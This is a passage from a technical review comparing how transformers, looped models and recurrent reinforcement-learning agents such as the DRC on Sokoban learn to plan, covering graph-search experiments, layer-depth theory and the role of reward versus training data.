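Searchformer and the Countdown models were first trained to reproduce searches, and Coconut was first trained on written proofs. HRM, TRM and most of the looped graph networks were trained only on problems and answers, so they learned any search they perform without examples to copy. Nobody has established what procedure HRM and TRM use.

*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* has the most complete evidence in this group that a model can learn to search without demonstrations. It trained five versions of a four-layer transformer from scratch on 400,000 problems similar to ProsQA, with distances of three to six edges. One version answered directly, one first wrote the shortest proof, and one had six pause tokens. The other two fed vectors back six times, as in Coconut, but were trained on answers alone, without a curriculum. One of these two, the bottleneck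 version, had to produce its answer from the vectors without further access to the problem.

On distances of seven to twelve edges, the two versions that fed vectors back did best and the version that wrote proofs did worst, despite its high accuracy at the distances it had trained on. It tended to choose its first step by the number of edges entering and leaving each neighbour of the start. When the researchers changed those numbers but not the correct answer, the model's choices changed too.

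To test whether the bottleneck version searched, they made pairs of problems that differed in two edges at a chosen depth, which reversed the answer. They then moved one vector from the model's run on one problem into its run on the other. Moving an early vector was enough to switch the answer if the changed edges were close to the start, but only later vectors worked if the edges were further away. A search that spreads outwards from the start should produce this order. The order was less clear in the other version that fed vectors back, and absent in the version with pause tokens.

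The network's parts also fit this account. Of the 20 attention heads and MLPs in the bottleneck version, eight were enough to reproduce its choice in about 91% of problems with long distances, compared with 56% for eight random ones. One head uses "A" to find a sentence such as "A is B" and retrieves "B". An MLP helps add the result to the next vector. Since six vectors were enough for twelve edges, the search must often cover more than one edge per step.

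The written proofs contained only the shortest path, with no wrong turns, so the version trained on them had no examples of search to learn from. Like the Countdown model trained only on correct solutions, it had to pick the right branch before writing anything. The long-distance test graphs were also built differently from the training graphs, which may have hurt a model that relied on local features. For these reasons, the result doesn't show that demonstrations prevent a model from learning to search. A fairer comparison would add a sixth version, trained on complete searches with dead ends and backtracking, and test it on the same long problems.

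## Transformers and recurrent agents compared as routes to planning

Networks that plan, or seem to, differ in architecture, training and task all at once:

| Network | Architecture | Training signal | What it represents | Search procedure | Causal evidence | Furthest reach | Gain from extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stan and Terry (mazes) | Six-layer transformers | Next token | Connections between squares | None found | Editing a connection can redirect the route | Not measured | Not tested |
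| Tree network of Brinkmann and colleagues | Six-layer transformer | Next token | Chain of nodes above the goal | Backward chaining | Swaps between trees confirm each step | 5 edges by climbing alone | Not tested |
| Graph network of Saparov and colleagues | Six-layer transformer | Next vertex, mixed lookaheads | Sets of connected vertices | Path merging | Removing attention links; nobody edited the sets | Lookahead 20 | Written search needs only three layers |
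| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B (star graphs) | Large transformers | Answers at a single depth | Not examined | Probably tracing back from the goal | None | Depth 5 learned, 8 or 9 afterwards | Depth 20 when writing the route |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (rhymes) | Large transformer | Next token, then further training | Candidate rhyme words | None found | Changing the planned word changes the ending and earlier words | One line of verse | Not tested |
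| Qwen3-14B (articles, rhymes) | Large transformer | Next token, then further training | Coming noun, rhyme sound | None found | Suppressing the noun makes "an" less likely | One word ahead | Not tested |
| DRC (Sokoban) | Recurrent convolutional network | Reward | Future moves at each square | Routes grow from boxes and targets | Editing the plan redirects the agent | Pushes 50 steps ahead | About 5% more medium levels |
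| Leela (chess) | 15-layer transformer | Results of a search program | Squares of later moves | Not identified | Patching those squares weakens the right move | Fifth move, perhaps seventh | Not tested |
| HRM (mazes) | Looped transformer | Correct answers | Draft routes | Not identified | Swapping states spoils the route | Routes of over 110 squares | Little on mazes after the first update |

The distances are measured in edges, words and Sokoban pushes, which take different amounts of work. Every pair of rows also differs in more than one respect. For example, the DRC is the only network here that learned from reward alone, but it is also the only one built from convolutions.

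### Serial steps in theory

A network's architecture limits how many steps it can take in a row. If the goal is 32 edges from the start, a transformer that reads the edges in its first layer and then follows one edge per layer needs 33 layers.

Faster methods double the length of the routes they can detect at each layer. One represents the graph as a table A with a row and a column for every vertex, and puts a 1 wherever an edge links two vertices and wherever a vertex meets itself, with 0 elsewhere. In $A^k$, the product of k copies of A, the entry for two vertices is above zero exactly when a route of at most k edges links them. A network that squares its latest result at every layer computes $A^2$, $A^4$, $A^8$, $A^{16}$ and $A^{32}$ in the five layers after the one that reads the edges. Path merging also doubles its reach at each layer.

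Attention can in principle do better than doubling. In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analysed, each layer computes roughly

$(hWh^{\top})\,h$

where h is the latest result and W holds the layer's parameters. Because h appears three times, one layer can triple the distance, and L layers can cover $3^L$ edges. Ye and colleagues also proved that such a network can't go further if its parameters are never negative. For any choice of parameters, some graph with a distance of $3^L+1$ edges will defeat it. The networks they trained fitted the formula even without that restriction, with two layers reliable up to nine edges and three layers up to 27.

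With all of these faster methods, the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the distance. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied this relationship in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. According to *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), the theory suggests that logarithmic growth is necessary as well as sufficient. Merrill and Sabharwal give an exact number of layers that is enough for any graph with n vertices:

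$18+2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$

The brackets mean rounding up. For a graph that consists of a single path, the methods compare like this:

| Method | 32 edges | 1,024 edges |
|---|---|---|
| One edge per layer | 33 layers | 1,025 layers |
| Doubling at every layer | 6 layers | 11 layers |
| Tripling, in the simplified transformer | 4 layers | 7 layers |
| Merrill and Sabharwal's construction | 30 layers | 40 layers |
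| Recurrent network, one edge per tick | 32 ticks | 1,024 ticks |
| Recurrent network, one edge per tick from each end | 16 ticks | 512 ticks |

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction saves almost nothing over following single edges on the short path, but a great deal on the long one. Its input is also very long, at $n^2+n^3$ tokens plus a short stretch that marks the start and the target. The short path has 33 vertices, so its input is about 37,000 tokens.

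The DRC runs three ticks per move. If its planned route grew by one square per tick from each end, it would finish planning a 32-step route during its sixth move. The real agent may plan faster, since each tick runs three layers.

So recurrence doesn't make a search faster. Its advantage is that the network can keep going for as long as it has ticks.

This freedom makes training slower. A transformer can process every position of a training text in parallel, while a general recurrent network has to finish each step before it starts the next. Mamba and similar designs avoid this by restricting how their state can change. Anokhin and colleagues explain that both these designs and fixed-depth transformers fall in complexity classes that researchers believe are weaker than those general recurrent networks can reach. They cite experiments on combining long series of permutations (reorderings of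 a set of items), in which single-layer recurrent networks succeeded at every length tested, while transformers needed more layers as the series grew.

### Why training may not find a search that fits

Most of the planning failures in transformers don't come from a shortage of layers. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B could not learn star graphs of depth 6. Solving these graphs takes at most seven layers if each layer follows one edge, or four if each layer doubles the distance covered, and large language models have dozens of layers.

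To prove their network's reach, Ye and colleagues set every W to the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Training has to reach those values from random ones through many small changes, most of which reduce the error on the current examples. If a cruder rule reduces that error sooner, training may settle on it.

Ye and colleagues worked out how this happens in their simplified transformer. If the network treats all vertices alike, each layer's parameters split into two parts. One part combines information only between vertices that share neighbours, and repeating it carries out the correct algorithm. The other adds up information from the whole graph, regardless of which vertices the edges link, and leads to the shortcut of guessing from the number of edges.

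Early in training, both parts grow because both get the easy pairs right. After that, connected pairs beyond the network's reach strengthen the shortcut, while unconnected vertices with many edges weaken it because the shortcut wrongly links them. In the experiments, a small share of graphs beyond the network's reach did no harm. The network still solved the separate-chains test perfectly as long as the local part made up at least roughly 90% of the parameters' total squared size.

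Recurrence may help more with this problem than with the number of steps, because a network that reuses its parameters only has to learn each step once. Looped transformers still sometimes need a curriculum to learn long chains.

### What reward adds to the pressure to plan

Hanna and Ameisen hypothesize that on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, adds pressure to plan. Under teacher forcing, a model that fails to predict "an" before "accountant" gets "an" from the training text anyway. With on-policy learning, it would have to continue from its own "a".

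Teacher forcing leaves some pressure to plan. The model is still penalized for predicting the wrong article. The error on a later word can also change the computation at earlier positions, because the later prediction draws on them through attention. The model can therefore benefit from preparing information in advance. But training doesn't reward it for choosing an earlier word that makes a later one possible, because the text has already fixed both. However, people wrote much of that text and often planned their sentences, so predicting their words well may require working out what they were leading up to.

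Reward also does less than one might expect to help a network *discover* a plan. Take a star graph, and suppose the network always completes a branch once it has entered it. If p is the probability it gives to the correct first node and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is also p. Policy-gradient training, which makes rewarded actions more likely, changes the parameters on average in the direction

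$\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$

Next-token prediction on the first node follows $\nabla\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct node. On any one graph, the gradient from reward points in the same direction but is scaled by $p$, so it is a tenth as large when the network guesses among ten branches. Reward gives the first move more weight relative to the easy moves after it, but it provides no extra information about how to find the right branch.

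Training with reward should help more when a network can earn some reward before it can plan far ahead. In Sokoban, an agent earns a point for each box on a target, and some levels need less foresight than others, so it can start with those and improve. Training with reward also doesn't require anyone to supply the correct moves.

There is little evidence from language models trained with reward, and much of it concerns written reasoning. Bush and colleagues compare the DRC's revisions of its plans with the self-corrections of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, but R1 writes its corrections out. Xu and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning in their star-graph experiments because it usually lets a model write out its intermediate steps, so success wouldn't show that the model had planned within a forward pass. Reward may even reduce the pressure for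 latent planning if a model can earn it more easily by writing the plan down.

Other comparisons don't isolate the effect of reward. With its reasoning switched off and no solved examples, GPT-5.4 reached depth 5 on star graphs, only one step further than GPT-4o. Reasoning models like GPT-5.4 normally receive a good deal of reinforcement learning, so a large effect on latent planning might have shown up. But the two models differ in many other ways, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate the causes. Instruction-tuned models plan better than their base versions on some tasks and slightly worse on others, but instruction tuning usually combines reward with training on ordinary examples.

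*Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) tried to reward latent reasoning directly in models that, like Coconut, feed vectors back to themselves before they answer. The training data doesn't specify what those vectors should contain, so the model gets only an indirect signal about them. The paper introduced a reinforcement-learning method to overcome this, but training was unstable and performance did not improve. This is evidence against the idea that reward readily produces latent planning, though a better method might succeed.

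*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) shows theoretically that policy-gradient training leads to a language model that writes a correct path for every pair of start and goal it saw in training. But the variety of its paths keeps shrinking even after it gets every training pair right, which leaves it fewer alternatives to explore on a new problem. The result covers the paths a model writes and doesn't establish what happens inside the model.

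To test Hanna and Ameisen's hypothesis directly, researchers could train two copies of one base model on the same prompts, without letting either write out its reasoning. One copy would learn from correct answers under teacher forcing, and the other from rewards for its own complete answers. They could then measure in each copy how strongly features for a planned word affect the words before it. No published study appears to have done this.

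### Other differences between the cases

In Sokoban, a bad early push can make the level unsolvable. An early mistake matters less when writing a rhyme, because a model can often find another word that fits. Even if both networks could plan equally well, the Sokoban agent would therefore benefit more from planning.

The networks also receive their problems in different forms. The DRC's input is a board with neighbouring squares already next to each other. Most of the graph transformers get a shuffled list of edges and must first match the edges that share a vertex. Ye and colleagues gave their transformer the table A itself, which puts all of a vertex's edges in one row, so it can skip this step. Part of the apparent difference in planning ability may therefore come from how hard the input is to read.

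Convolution gives the DRC another advantage, which the flat LSTM lacked. It reuses an operation across the board, whereas recurrence reuses one over time.

The models differ greatly in size and training data. HRM learned from 1,000 mazes, the DRC that Bush and colleagues studied from 250 million moves, and Saparov and colleagues' graph network from 883 million examples. A large language model has far more parameters than any of these, but it has to use them for everything in its training text. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that it learns to plan piecemeal, starting with tasks that are common and reduce its error most. A model might learn to choose between "a" and "an" but never learn to plan a couplet, because articles are much more frequent. On this view, a small network trained only on Sokoban could plan further ahead than a language model thousands of times its size.

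Researchers also have to decide what to look for. Bush and colleagues reasoned that a Sokoban plan would probably consist of facts about individual squares, because what happens to a square depends on its neighbours. Each of their smaller probes therefore needed only 160 parameters. A language model's plan could concern any word, sound or idea and be stored at almost any position, but interventions such as those of Ma and Rui can test only the positions that researchers choose. Researchers may therefore have missed plans in language models, and the Sokoban agent's plans may have been unusually easy to find.

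### Experiments on a single task

No published experiment appears to train a transformer and a recurrent agent like the DRC on the same planning task and then look for plans inside both, though there are partial comparisons.

On Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs, Mamba learned the same shortcut as the transformers and also failed, even though it carries a state along the sequence. This is evidence that training matters more than architecture, but Mamba's recurrence is a restricted kind, and a general recurrent network might have done better.

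The Sokoban comparison by Anokhin and colleagues isolates recurrence better. To match the computation per step, they estimated it as

$W\approx L\cdot E\cdot C(d)$

Here L is the number of layers, E is the number of blocks that run in parallel in each layer, and C(d) is the cost of one block of width d. A network with fewer layers could therefore have more or wider blocks. The LSTM parts of the Sokoban agents are designed to manage memory, so they might have put the agents without carried memory at a disadvantage. Anokhin and colleagues repeated the test with simpler convolutional blocks. The only architectural difference was then one extra connection in the recurrent networks, which fed the final state from the previous step into the first layer. The recurrent networks again stopped benefiting from extra layers sooner. Extra parallel blocks helped both kinds of network, so the advantage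 of recurrence was specific to depth.

They then applied the same idea to transformers. They compared a recurrent transformer, which passed its final residual stream to the first layer at the next token, with a standard one. Both were trained on about one billion tokens of web text. With the smallest amount of computation, the recurrent transformer reached a validation loss (its prediction error on unseen text) of about 3.51 with two layers. The best standard transformer did about as well but needed 16 layers.

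So a recurrent state can replace layers in a transformer too. But a model can predict most words on a web page without a plan, and Anokhin and colleagues did not look for plans inside these language models. They also say their training method may be part of the reason that extra layers stopped helping early. It passes error signals back through only a limited number of steps, which may have made deep recurrent networks harder to improve for a reason unrelated to planning.

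Their explanation also implies that recurrence between steps should help only when successive steps belong to the same problem, as when an agent refines its plan while walking down a corridor. A model that must immediately name the right branch of a star graph has no easy earlier moves during which to plan, so ticks within a single step would be more useful than memory between steps.

### The strongest arguments for each explanation

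The DRC is the main evidence for recurrence and reward as a route to planning. It learned without demonstrations, and its plans cover dozens of moves, improve with extra time and carry over from one move to the next. Its mechanism also helps explain why recurrence is useful, because the agent can keep extending a route by reusing the kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues found. None of the transformers in the table has all of these properties. Leela comes closest in playing strength, but it learned from the results of a search program.

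Neither recurrence nor training by reward is clearly necessary for planning, and the two together are not enough for strong play. The flat LSTM had both and did much worse than the DRC. Bush and colleagues report evidence that a ResNet trained by reward plans, even though it has no recurrence. Leela looks ahead without having learned from reward, so looking ahead does not require training by reward.

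However, experiments that change little besides the training data support the case for a well-chosen data distribution. Saparov and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Frydenlund all turned failure into success by changing the training graphs, without adding recurrence or reward.

The data explanation might even apply to the DRC, because its training levels varied in difficulty, much like the mixture of short and long lookaheads that helps transformers.

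Even with balanced data, Saparov and colleagues' transformer training runs rarely succeeded on the largest graphs. People who knew which shortcuts to block had to design the balanced graphs carefully, and nobody designs ordinary text that way. An architecture that reuses one learned step might depend less on carefully designed data.

The evidence that training data is the explanation is currently better controlled, while the DRC is the more complete example of planning. Two experiments would help to separate the explanations. One would train the DRC only on levels that need the same large number of pushes before any reward. If it failed, as transformers do on star graphs of a single depth, its original success would be largely due to the easier levels. The other would train two copies of a transformer on the same Sokoban levels, with one token per square. One copy would learn from reward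 and the other by imitating the DRC's moves. If only the copy trained by reward formed plans that controlled its moves, that would directly support Hanna and Ameisen's hypothesis. If both did, the puzzles themselves would be the more likely cause.
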